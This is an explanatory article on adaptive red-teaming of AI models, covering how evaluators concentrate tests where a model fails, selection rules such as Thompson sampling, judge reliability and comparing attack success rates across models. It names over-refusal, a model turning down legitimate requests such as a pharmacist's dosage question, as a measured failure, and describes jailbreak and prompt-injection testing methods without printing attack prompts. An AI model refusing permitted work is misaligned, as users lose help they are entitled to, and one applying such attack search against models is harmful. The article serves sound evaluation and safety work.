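# Adaptive Red-Teaming: Testing an AI Model Further in the Categories Where It Failed Most

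## How a baseline run and a follow-up run work

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it fail, so that its developers learn of its faults before users or attackers run into them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, describes it as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of AI developers. The testers may be people, other AI models, or both. In adaptive red-teaming, the evaluator first tests the model broadly, then uses the rest of the testing budget on the kinds of situation in which the model failed most.

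The usual alternative to red-teaming is a benchmark, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks. This makes systems easy to compare. According to the report, red-teaming has the advantage that a red team can tailor its tests to a particular system and search for the worst behaviour. The report also cautions that the outcome can change with who is on the red team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of testing they do and whether the model has tools, and that a red team finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

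NIST (2025) used both methods in a pilot study. In one scenario, chatbots had to discuss television series without giving away the plot. For the fixed part, NIST wrote the prompts in advance, including one from a viewer of *Friends* who wanted no spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22. For the red-teaming part, human testers conversed freely with a chatbot and tried to get it to reveal an ending. Afterwards, they filled in a questionnaire on whether they had had to change their strategy during the conversation. Spoilers are a harmless stand-in for damaging disclosures, such as private or dangerous information.

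Red-teaming traditionally produced a description of a weakness and how the testers reached it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that it increasingly produces an attack success rate instead, which is the fraction of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Researchers then use this rate to claim that one system is safer than another. The disagreement about adaptive red-teaming begins here, because adapting the test to the model changes what the rate means, although it does no harm to a description.

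### Items, cells and judges

The target model is the model being tested. Each test case, called an item, is either a prompt or a scenario with tools such as a mailbox or a database. Items are grouped into categories by the kind of failure they test for, such as privacy leakage or over-refusal, where a model turns down a legitimate request. Over-refusal is included because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In NIST's pilot, a chatbot likewise committed a violation if it either released a spoiler or withheld permitted information.

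Each item also has a context, which is the setting in which the failure may occur, such as a language, a user role, or a task in which the model uses tools. A cell is one category in one context. For example, over-refusal with a pharmacist as the user is a cell. An item in it might ask for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, and the model would fail by refusing. Another cell is privacy leakage in a tool-using task, where an item might give the model a customer database and have a caller ask for someone else's address.

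Pairing each risk with a context matters because a model may guard private data well in an English chat and badly once it has a database to search. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a grid of such pairs for Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, a Microsoft Research system. The 12 rows are risk categories, including over-refusal and prompt injection (text from an untrusted source meant to override the instructions the model should follow). The nine columns are abilities, such as handling several languages or keeping tool use within bounds, which serve roughly as contexts. An evaluator can see which of the 108 cells have had few or no tests, and whether a model's failures are in one column or spread over several.

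A judge, either a person or another AI model working from a written rubric, decides whether each response is a failure. *What Counts as Attack Success* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an attack succeeded. In a control experiment by Zhang and colleagues, seven AI models each judged the same stored prompts and answers from one target model, and the resulting failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. That range is narrow in absolute terms, but for a model that fails less than 5% of the time, it is as large as the failure rate being measured.

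Human judges also have trouble telling whether a chatbot has broken its rules. NIST's annotators answered "unable to determine" in 111 of their 741 uncalibrated judgements. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends checking an AI judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and using the same criteria and graders for every model.

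### From the baseline to the follow-up

The evaluator fixes the grid, the number of items per cell and the judge before seeing any results. For example, a grid with 10 categories and 6 contexts has 60 cells, so with 10 items per cell, the baseline run has 600 items. The run follows the same plan whatever the target model does.

This example uses two invented models. Model A fails 10% of the time in every cell. Model B fails 40% of the time in four cells and 2% of the time in the other 56. If every cell has equal weight, B's overall failure rate is (4 × 40% + 56 × 2%) / 60, or about 4.5%. The evaluator doesn't know these rates and sees only counts, which on average would be as follows.

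| | Cells | Baseline items | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Model B, weak cells | 4 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| Model B, other cells | 56 | 560 | 2% | about 11 |

Next the evaluator counts the failures in each cell and applies a selection rule to decide, from the results so far, which cells to test next. This example uses the simplest rule, which selects the four cells with the most failures. Other rules are partly random, so that a rarely tested cell can still be selected.

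The follow-up run puts 100 new items into each of the four cells, 400 in all. An evaluator with a large bank of written cases can draw the items from it. Otherwise a generator, either a person or an AI model, writes new items or rewrites old ones (Zhang and colleagues call this role the Challenger). A generator may keep rewording a question that succeeded, and 40 failures on near-copies of one question amount to one finding. To reduce such repetition, CART shows the generator short descriptions of the 12 most recent tests and the five with the highest risk scores, and requires the next test to differ from them, for example in language, format or the user's role.

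Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, include the same concern in the mathematical definition of their search. The search looks for the set of prompts with the highest total vulnerability score, weighted by the importance of each category, under three constraints: the set may not exceed a maximum size, its diversity must stay above a minimum, and at least a given share of the categories must have a prompt that scores above a detection threshold. The third constraint keeps a search from counting as thorough when it has only found many variants of one trick.

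The target model then answers the new items, and the judge marks them with the same rubric as in the baseline, because a change of rubric would look like a change in the model. Ten items per cell are too few to guarantee that the baseline identified B's four truly weak cells, but if it did, the follow-up yields about 160 failures. Adding the 27 from the baseline gives about 187 failures in 1,000 tests, or 18.7%.

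This 18.7% is B's discovered failure rate, the share of the tests run that failed. It depends on where the evaluator put the tests as well as on B. It is about four times B's overall failure rate, which is the rate over a mix of cells that the evaluator stated before testing. The two rates are easy to confuse, and confusing them can make B look worse than A, although A fails more than twice as often overall. Zhang and colleagues warn against this mistake when reporting their own results. Their failure rates describe what the test policy discovered and are not meant to estimate how often failures happen in deployment.

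The last step is the report. A usable report gives the number of tests and failures in each cell and keeps the baseline and follow-up separate, so that a reader can work out either rate. CART saves the prompt, response, verdict and origin of every test, but its published results don't include per-cell counts or confidence intervals. The failures themselves go to the developer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes one routine for handling them, in which testers sort the successful attacks, turn some into reproducible test cases, and add these to the standing test suite as regression tests. Developers rerun such tests after each change to check that old faults have not come back.

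Working systems don't follow this scheme exactly. CART, for example, has no separate follow-up batch. It updates its records after every test and uses them to choose the next one. Its broad phase is also much smaller than ten items per cell. It tries each category once, so at most 12 of the 108 cells get a test. In one run of 99 rounds, those 12 tests produced no failures, so CART had to find the weak categories after the broad phase. The first failure came in round 13, and 58 of the 87 later tests (67%) went to the two categories that proved weakest.

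### What the evaluator wants to know

Whether this is a sensible way to use 400 tests depends on their purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they decide anything else, and says that this purpose should determine how strictly they standardise prompts and settings. Its guide covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but the advice applies there too, because red-teamers have at least three different aims.

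One purpose is to find failures so that someone can repair them. Even a single failure is useful if the testers can reproduce it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that such a failure proves the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of passes can rule out. The evaluator wants as many distinct and serious failures as the budget allows, and A's failures don't need to resemble B's.

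An evaluator may instead want to estimate how often a model fails. This requires counting passes as well as failures and stating which mix of cells the rate applies to. Equal weighting is one option, but the rate can change a lot with the mix. If 1% of users' requests fall in B's four weak cells, B fails about 2.4% of the time; if half do, it fails 21% of the time. Kaur adds that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling. Measuring low rates also takes many tests. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 tests before a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The baseline has enough items for the model as a whole (600), but far too few for a single cell (ten).

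The remaining aim is to rank models, for a buyer choosing between two of them or a developer comparing this year's version with last year's. Somewhat too strict a judge is less of a problem here, provided the same strictness applies to all the models. But the scores have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying quantity, defined by a distribution of attacks and a criterion for success, and that comparing two rates makes sense only if their underlying quantities are comparable. An adaptive test changes the distribution of attacks from one model to the next, so adaptation causes the most trouble when the aim is to rank models.

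### Three costs and four views

The first drawback is a loss of standardisation, because A and B no longer face the same items and another evaluator has no single test to run on a third model. The scores may also no longer be comparable, because each gives more weight to that model's own four worst cells and so summarises a different mix of questions. The items may also overfit the target model, meaning that items generated from one model's failures make that model fail but few others. Transfer is the degree to which such items make other models fail too.

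An evaluator can handle these drawbacks in four ways. The first is to follow the failures and accept the drawbacks, on the view that a red team exists to find faults. The second is to give every model the same test, so that any difference in the scores comes from the models. The third is to adapt and then reweight. Early results steer the follow-up, but the evaluator records how likely each cell was to receive tests and uses those records to estimate an overall failure rate. The fourth is to adapt on a shared difficulty scale, as in some examinations where candidates answer different questions of known difficulty and still receive scores on one scale. An evaluator can also combine these approaches. For example, they could rank A and B on the 600 baseline items alone, give B's 160 follow-up failures to its developer for repair, and measure the failure rate of those four cells again on a confirmation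 set of fresh items that played no part in choosing the cells.

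## The case for following the failures

An evaluator who wants Model B repaired has little reason to spread the 400 follow-up tests evenly. They would find about 18 failures if spread over all 60 cells, but about 160 if concentrated in the four weak cells. For Model A, which fails 10% of the time everywhere, 400 tests would find about 40 failures however they were distributed. The case for following the failures therefore depends on failures being clustered, and it is stronger when the number of tests is small compared with the number of situations to test.

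### Small budgets and clustered failures

A model's failures can be heavily concentrated in some scenarios. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) used 824 recorded trials in which an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o handled airline bookings, cancellations and payments. The trials covered 70 scenarios, with 6 to 17 attempts at each, because the agent could succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. It never failed in 24 of the scenarios. An evaluator who tests every scenario equally runs about a third of the trials on those 24.

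The two researchers then replayed the recorded trials to see what different selection rules would have found. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a failure in a scenario that called for an irreversible action. With a budget of 50 trials, testing every category equally found 25% of the weighted failures that a rule with perfect foresight would have found, and the best adaptive rule found 86%. With 700 trials the figures were 81% and nearly 100%, so adaptation matters less once the evaluator can run almost every trial. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury consider the small budget realistic, because developers test an agent again after every change to the model or its instructions.

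The agent in the study failed often, though. The study's cost figures imply that equal testing found a failure in about 22 of 50 trials, so an adaptive rule had failures to follow almost at once. The strong chat model in CART's 99-round run didn't fail until round 13, so the search had much less to follow. A small number of tests on a model that fails once in a thousand would probably find no failures to follow.

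A fixed test set also doesn't adapt to the failures it reveals. Suppose a model refuses to tell a pharmacist the maximum dose of a painkiller. The developer will want to know whether it also refuses nurses, whether it refuses for other drugs, and whether one word in the question caused the refusal. The developer can learn this from a fixed set only if its writer happened to include the right variants. A fixed set can also miss a weakness because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an item may contain the right risk in the wrong setting, so that the model passes.

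This argument also applies to testing without attacks. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) describes tests in which AI assistants answered natural questions about meetings, with no attempt to trick them. A search that learned from the judge's feedback found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning did.

### What a developer needs for a repair

Someone who has to repair a model needs to know where it fails and why, and a single failure rarely shows this. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) distinguishes a failure case, one wrong answer, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of errors with a common cause. For example, one wrong answer about a contract is a case, but if the model overlooks an exception whenever a clause contains more than one, that is a mode, and a developer can act on it.

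Finding a failure mode takes several related failures, which is a good reason to concentrate tests. ProbeLLM first has a language model describe each error, then groups failures by the question and the error description together. Grouping by the question alone would mostly produce topics, such as chemistry or law. For each group, ProbeLLM then prompts a language model with a few typical failures and some borderline ones, each borderline failure paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. The pairs show roughly where the weakness stops, and without that information a developer may repair too much or too little.

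Some evidence suggests that finding a model's failures helps repair them. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on the failures they had found, the models improved on error-prone questions and held steady on general benchmarks. The gains increased until about 150 to 200 training examples and then fell slightly, possibly because the extra failures were redundant. In proof-of-concept experiments reported in *EvalTree* (2025), a language model wrote training data aimed at weaknesses that testing had identified. This worked slightly better than taking training data directly from the questions used to find the weaknesses.

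Both results are more about ordinary abilities than safety. Zhang and colleagues propose the same use for CART's findings but haven't tried it. They warn against training on generated tests before people or several judges have reviewed them. They also want separate items for training and evaluation, since a model that has memorised the test items can appear fixed when it isn't.

### Turning failure counts into tests

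Allocating tests in proportion to failures is less drastic than taking the worst few cells. A cell with four failures gets four times as many tests as a cell with one. The table shows the results of both rules for Model B, assuming the baseline produced exactly the expected number of failures in each cell. It also includes a cautious version of the proportional rule, which adds one imaginary failure to every cell.

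| Rule for placing 400 tests | Tests in B's four weak cells | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers in all 60 cells | 27 | 18 |
| Proportional, with one failure added per cell | 92 | 43 |
| Proportional to failures | 235 | 97 |
| Worst four cells only | 400 | 160 |

Testing only the worst four cells further does much better than the other rules here because the example assumes the baseline found the right four. If the baseline misses a weak cell, that cell gets no more tests and the mistake is never corrected. The plain proportional rule has a milder form of the same fault, since a cell that passed all ten baseline items also gets no more tests. Adding an imaginary failure to every cell gives each one another chance, but 308 of the 400 tests then go to the 56 strong cells.

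Recalculating the shares after each batch creates another problem. Under the proportional rule, a cell with more failures gets more tests, and more tests produce more failures even if the cell is no weaker than its neighbour. A few chance failures early on can therefore give a cell a growing share of the tests. Ranking cells by failure rate instead of failure count prevents this, but then a cell with one failure in one test outranks a cell with nine failures in ten.

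A common fix is to test the scenario with the highest failure rate most of the time and choose at random otherwise. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested a version that chose at random 10% of the time and treated untested scenarios as having a 100% failure rate. In 50 trials, it found 66% of the weighted failures that perfect foresight would have found. That is well above what testing every scenario equally found, but the 10% is arbitrary and stays the same however much the evaluator has learned.

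### Thompson sampling

CART uses a rule called Thompson sampling, which explores less as the evidence builds up. It represents what the evaluator knows about each category as a probability distribution over possible failure rates. Before any test, the distribution is flat, so every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After f failures in n tests, it is

Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1),

a standard distribution whose mean is (f + 1) / (n + 2). Each failure adds one to the first number, and each pass adds one to the second.

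To choose the next test, CART draws one random failure rate from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. It then updates that category's counts and draws again. The spread of the distributions matters as much as their means, as three possible records show.

| Results so far | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a draw above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
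| 3 failures in 10 tests | Beta(4, 8) | 33% | 13 points | 3% |
| 0 failures in 1 test | Beta(1, 2) | 33% | 24 points | 16% |
| 0 failures in 10 tests | Beta(1, 11) | 8% | 8 points | below 0.01% |

The first two records have the same mean, one third, although the model has failed three times in one category and never in the other. After a single pass, the evaluator knows so little that a high failure rate remains plausible. If these were the only two categories, the one with a single test would be chosen next 46% of the time. After ten passes in ten tests, and with the other category's record unchanged, that chance would be under 5%. The rule chooses a category less often as its passes accumulate, but the chance never reaches zero.

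The method is equally gradual in following a failure. Suppose the model has passed one test in each of 12 categories, so each category has about an 8% chance of being tested next. If the model then fails the second test in one category, that category's chance of being tested next rises to about 19%, and each of the other 11 falls to about 7%. Testing concentrates heavily on a category only after repeated failures.

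Huang and colleagues instead use an upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for lack of testing to each category's observed failure rate and always picks the category with the highest total. In the two-category example, this method always picks the category with one test next if the multiplier that sets the bonus is above about 0.28, and never if it is lower. Thompson sampling needs no such multiplier, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues prefer it.

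CART's judge records how serious each failure is, and these scores shape the reports, but the draw uses only the failure counts. A category with twenty trivial failures therefore gets more tests than one with two grave failures. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury multiply each draw by the scenario's consequence score, so a payment scenario can be chosen over a lookup that fails more often. Their cost figures imply that the simple failure-rate rule found about 42 failures in 50 trials and their best rule about 44, so most of the difference in the weighted scores came from finding worse failures.

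The paper's best rule also uses results from each scenario to estimate failure rates in others. After every trial, a regression predicts the failure rate of every scenario, including untested ones, from features known in advance, such as whether the scenario involves a payment. The rule counts each prediction as two imaginary tests, so real results soon outweigh it. The regression helped only at budgets of 50 and 100 trials.

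At 50 trials, Thompson sampling without these predictions found 82%, the same as a simpler rule that picks the category with the highest consequence-weighted failure rate and explores 10% of the time. At 300 trials, Thompson sampling found 90% and the simpler rule found 83%. These results suggest that adapting matters more than the exact rule, at least when there are very few trials.

### How CART runs the loop

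CART first tests each category once, in a phase called reconnaissance. After that, it normally uses a source case for every fourth test. A source case is a stored test from a published benchmark or a catalogue of known risks. Using these cases keeps a long run from drifting away from documented risks.

On the remaining turns, CART pursues weaknesses with probability 0.55, by sampling a category and picking a strategy at random from those meant for closer investigation, such as retesting the same weakness in a different format. Otherwise, it samples a category and uses any eligible strategy. After reconnaissance, roughly 25% of turns go to source cases, 41% to pursuing weaknesses and 34% to general testing.

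The generator then writes the item. It receives the instruction to differ from earlier tests, along with recent results from the chosen category, including excerpts from the responses and the judge's reasons. It must record what it changed, such as the language or the user's role, so that a reviewer can check whether the new item is really different.

Finally, CART labels each item with its origin. An item may be an unchanged source case (used only in the fixed comparison test), an adaptation of one, a freer expansion of one, or the generator's own invention. The labels help a reviewer judge whether a failure is new or already known from a public benchmark. CART assigns them using the run's records, not by comparing texts, so an invented item is still labeled as invented even if it closely resembles a public one.

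An adaptive run is slow. Each round calls the generator, the target model and the judge, so 1,000 rounds take about 3,000 model calls before any retries or tool use. Evaluators can test several models in parallel, but the rounds within a run must happen one after another because each depends on the last result.

### Twelve categories or 108 cells

CART samples over its 12 risk categories rather than the 108 cells of its full grid because covering every cell would take too many tests. One reconnaissance test per cell would take 108 tests, more than the whole 99-round run. Ten per cell would take 1,080, more than the 1,000 rounds that Zhang and colleagues allowed for each run on a text-only model.

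The drawback of this saving is that a category's average can hide a bad cell. Suppose a model fails prompt-injection tests 40% of the time when it uses tools and 2% of the time in each of the other eight columns. If every column is tested equally, its failure rate for the category is about 6%. A category where it fails 8% of the time in every column would look weaker and get more tests. CART's generator is given recent failures and may steer towards tool use as a result, but the selection rule doesn't ensure this.

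One compromise is to choose in two stages. For larger sets of categories, Zhang and colleagues suggest that CART first choose a branch and then a category within it. An evaluator could treat contexts the same way. After 12 reconnaissance tests, the evaluator would run nine more in each category that looked weak, one for each context. With two weak categories, that would make 30 tests instead of 108. But the extra tests only go to categories that looked weak in the first stage, and a category with one bad context in nine will usually pass its single reconnaissance test and may wait a long time for another.

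### Filling a grid and setting minimums

Some earlier systems did search cell by cell. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles of request, and kept the most effective item found so far for each cell. A language model adapted an item from one cell to fit another, and a judge decided whether the new version should replace the item already there. The system also put more effort into cells that still lacked an effective item, whereas CART puts more into areas where items have already succeeded.

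After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 stored items worked against two of Meta's Llama models. This is the share of cells in which the search eventually found an item that worked, so it is a poor measure of how often the models fail. The items are more useful for showing developers where the models fail, and Samvelyan and colleagues found that training a model on them made it more resistant to later rounds of the same search.

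Wei and colleagues instead get breadth by constraining their search. They use six categories, including data theft and tool misuse, and a limit of 1,000 prompts. The set must score at least 0.7 for diversity and at least 0.8 for coverage, which means at least five of the six categories. The search starts with separate prompts for each category, then repeatedly alters them, keeping versions that score higher or add variety and dropping redundant ones. When the researchers removed the coverage requirement, the search found nearly as many failures, but in only two categories.

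Wei and colleagues count a category as covered only if the search finds a failure in it, whereas CART's reconnaissance covers a category by testing it, whatever the result. If a model has no weakness in two of the six categories, no one can honestly meet their requirement, and insisting on it creates pressure to accept doubtful failures. A minimum number of tests per category would protect against blind spots without assuming that every model fails in every category.

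### Describing weaknesses in words

All these methods need someone to draw up the categories beforehand. *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) introduces an approach, called task elicitation, in which a language model describes the contexts where the target model is weak instead. The target model first answers an ordinary benchmark, and the system saves its answers and written reasoning. An evaluator agent, a language model with instructions and access to these results, then reads a sample of right and wrong answers. It proposes a hypothesis about where the target model goes wrong and writes a new question to test it. The agent then uses the result to revise the hypothesis and tries again.

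The descriptions can be specific. In legal questions, the agents found that the target model did poorly on long clauses with several exceptions and on clauses that look alike but differ in wording. For politeness, one context where it did poorly was a polite remark in an impolite conversation. Few people would think to put these on a grid. The agents wrote harder questions when they could see which answers were wrong, and harder ones still when they could read the target model's reasoning.

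New questions need checking, because a badly written one can make a sound model appear to fail. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, a judge model rejected between 40% and 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject. A diversity check removed a further 20% to 50%. Producing about 50 accepted questions took roughly a million input tokens (words or parts of words), so the method suits investigating a weakness better than running a broad first test.

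Verbal descriptions also make poor categories for counting tests. "Long clauses with several exceptions" has no clear boundary, and another agent might describe the same weakness differently, so nobody can say how many tests each context received or compare those counts between models. In the forecasting experiments, the system kept generating questions until 30 had exceeded a chosen level of inconsistency, then wrote 30 similar ones. A failure rate on those 60 questions would largely reflect how the researchers selected them. The method is good at suggesting why a model fails, but its discovered failure rate is even less informative than CART's.

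### When a search repeats itself

Any rule that rewards failures also rewards near-copies of a question that made the model fail. Thompson sampling does not correct for this, because it treats each test as an independent sample from the category. Suppose the model has failed three of ten tests in a category, and the generator then rewords one successful question 20 times and gets 20 more failures. The record is now 23 failures in 30 tests, with an estimated failure rate of 75%. The category will now win most of the draws because of one question.

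The other rules also collapse, in different ways. Under the worst-cells or proportional rule, near-copies of a failure inflate a cell's failure count, so the cell gets more tests. In a constrained search, one failure in each of five categories meets the coverage requirement, so without the diversity requirement the remaining prompts could all be variants of one trick. An evaluator agent can keep testing its own hypothesis and neglect others. In one of the forecasting runs by Brown and colleagues, the share of questions about sports, politics and economics shrank over time, while the share about technology and AI stayed large.

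The most direct way to avoid repetitive tests is to reject near-copies before they reach the target model. How well this works depends on how many earlier tests each new one is compared with. CART's generator is given short descriptions of at most 17 earlier tests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an old pattern can return once it drops off the list. Samvelyan and colleagues compare each new item only with the one it came from. Brown and colleagues compare each new question with the whole original benchmark and every question generated so far, and fetch new examples for the agent if the question is too similar. Even this comparison can miss that two differently worded questions expose the same fault.

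*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that relying on one highly effective strategy finds more failures but narrows what the evaluator learns. One way to discourage this is to limit the credit for each failure mode. Huang and colleagues set a goal for their search that counts only a fixed number of failures per mode. With a limit of five, 40 failures of one kind earn five points, while five failures of each of eight kinds earn 40. But they use this goal as a guide to design. Their actual selection rule still follows the raw failure rate, and they rely on a separate search for new topics to keep the questions varied.

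Some follow-up tests also have to go to cells that look safe, because a cell that fails a quarter of the time still passes ten tests in a row about 6% of the time. The evaluator of Model B could put 300 tests into the four worst cells and spread 100 across the other 56. This would be expected to find about 38 fewer failures than putting all 400 into the worst four, but it would check the other cells again. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that if their method gives a scenario few trials because it hasn't yet failed, evaluators should consider it unexamined and not report it as safe.

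## The case for giving every model the same test

A buyer choosing between Model A and Model B learns little from two reports on two different tests. If both models answer the same items under the same conditions, and one judge marks all the answers, any gap between their scores comes from the models or from chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. A third model released next year can take the same test and be compared with the first two. Anyone who has the items can repeat the test and see which ones each model failed.

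Safety testing has often lacked such a common test. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 language models through the same five safety benchmarks because developers who reported safety results generally chose their own narrow selection. They cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, and evaluators had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on more efficient ways to test language models, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that adaptive testing can again leave models without a common test.

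### Detecting smaller differences

Shared items also make a comparison more precise. If A and B stand for two measured failure rates, the variance of the gap between them, meaning how much it would vary if the evaluator repeated the test with fresh items, is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the two models tend to fail the same items. A sample with unusually many hard items then raises both failure rates, and much of the excess cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. If each model gets its own separately drawn items, the covariance is zero and this cancellation does not occur.

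Suppose a developer gives the old and new versions of a model the same 600 items, with these results.

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fails | 36 | 24 |
| Old version passes | 6 | 534 |

The old version failed 60 items (10%) and the new one 42 (7%). With separate sets of 600 items, the standard error of this 3-point gap would be about 1.6 points. The gap would be slightly under two standard errors, so the developer couldn't rule out chance. With shared items, the standard error is 0.9 points, less than a third of the gap. To get the same precision from separate sets, the developer would need about 1,900 items per version.

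The developer can also test the difference item by item. The 570 items on which the versions agree don't show which is better. Of the 30 on which they disagree, the new version did better on 24. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The other six items deserve a closer look because the new version failed them and the old one didn't.

Results from Arena, a company that ranks AI models, show how much the choice of test requests can matter. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena gave 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download) the same 735 dangerous requests, five times each. The weakest, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, complied in 44% of runs. If every request had been equally likely to succeed, about 95% would have worked at least once in five runs. Only 68% did, so the model was far more vulnerable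 to some requests than to others. A different selection of requests could therefore have given it a quite different failure rate.

The gain in precision depends on how much the models' failures overlap. Two versions of the same model often fail the same items. Models with different weaknesses may share few failures, in which case the covariance is close to zero or negative.

Losing the covariance only reduces precision, and an evaluator can make up for that with more items. The bigger problem is that testing each model further where it failed changes what its score measures, and more items don't fix that.

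### How the ranking reverses

Model A looks worse than Model B on the baseline items, but B looks four times as bad as A in a follow-up run on each model's own four worst cells. A has no truly weak cells. Its worst four looked bad on the baseline only by chance, so its failure rate on them in the follow-up is no higher than elsewhere.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, same 600 items | 10% | 4.5% |
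| Follow-up, each model's own worst four cells | about 10% | about 40% |
| Follow-up rate divided by baseline rate | 1 | about 9 |

Both sets of figures are correct. The follow-up rate depends on how many failures a model has and how concentrated they are. The order changes because B's failures are highly concentrated, while A's are spread evenly.

Running follow-up tests only in the worst cells can also hide progress between versions. Suppose A's developer cuts the failure rate to 1% in 56 cells and leaves it at 10% in the other four. A's overall failure rate falls from 10% to 1.6%, but a follow-up run in the worst four cells would still give 10%.

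The comparison a buyer needs depends on who will use the model. Ordinary users will run into failures more often with A than with B if their requests are spread across the cells. An attacker can choose the setting and would look for B's weak cells, so a buyer worried about attackers has good reason to care about the 40%. The evaluator could compare worst cells without adapting the test, by giving both models 100 items in every cell, but that would take 6,000 tests per model instead of 1,000.

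### What public comparisons standardise

The testing company Gray Swan writes its own safety benchmarks, runs new models on them and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. In early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. In one test, of safeguards against chemical-weapons misuse, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But Astra's report had 16 results and Neon's had eight, so readers can compare the two models only on the benchmarks they share.

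Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with an adversarial one the company wrote. The index rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on related subjects, with more weight on the refusals.

The set-up differs between models, however. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters around the model. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers. The company reasons that a motivated attacker would encounter the models in these forms. That is sensible for estimating risk, but a gap between an open-weight model and a proprietary one may come partly from the filters.

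Giving every model the same test requires more than identical items. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also covers model settings and scoring criteria, according to the announcement by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Even with all this fixed, the test items can be unfair if their writers developed them against one of the models. Red-teamers at Scale Labs wrote 91.5% of the prompts for one safety test without targeting any model, so that the prompts wouldn't accidentally favour one.

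### When the same items aren't enough

Chouldechova and colleagues require that the quantities underlying attack success rates be comparable and that the rates be valid measurements of those quantities. A comparison of two models can fail either condition even when both answer identical items.

Unequal numbers of attempts often make comparisons misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which two attack methods scored 89% and 31% against the same model. The first method had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the second had one. With 392 attempts, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. The effect is milder in Arena's results, where the 15 models complied in about 15% of single runs on average, but complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. A comparison between models is fair only if they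 all get the same number of attempts and the evaluator counts successes in the same way.

The judge can cause trouble with the second condition. Suppose a model truly fails at rate α. The judge catches some share of the real failures, called the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the acceptable responses, called the false positive rate (FPR). The expected score is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

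In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet the measured failure rate is 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable responses, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable responses. A judge that is equally accurate on two equally safe models can therefore create a 14-point gap between them. The researchers recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target model.

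This can affect a ranking. *What Counts as Attack Success* compared eight ways of judging the same stored outputs, and in one comparison the choice of judge and cutoff changed which model looked more robust. The format of the test matters too. Cisco tested a group of models with single messages and with longer conversations, and got different rankings.

### The same effort instead of the same items

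Another option is to use the same procedure and effort for every model but let the test items differ. This suits a buyer who wants to know how hard each model is to break.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, does this in part. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were assembled at random and 500 were chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They ran all 1,500 against four leading models, using harmful requests from five domains, including biological threats and cyberattacks.

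The first stage tries each attack on eight requests per domain for each model. If the attack works on at least half of them, it moves on to 24 new requests, and if it works on half of those, to the full set of 72. An attack that works on at least 75% of the full set counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The later tests differ between models, but every model faces the same starting attacks, rules for continuing and final threshold. An attack that would just reach 75% on the full set has only about a 2% chance of failing the first stage.

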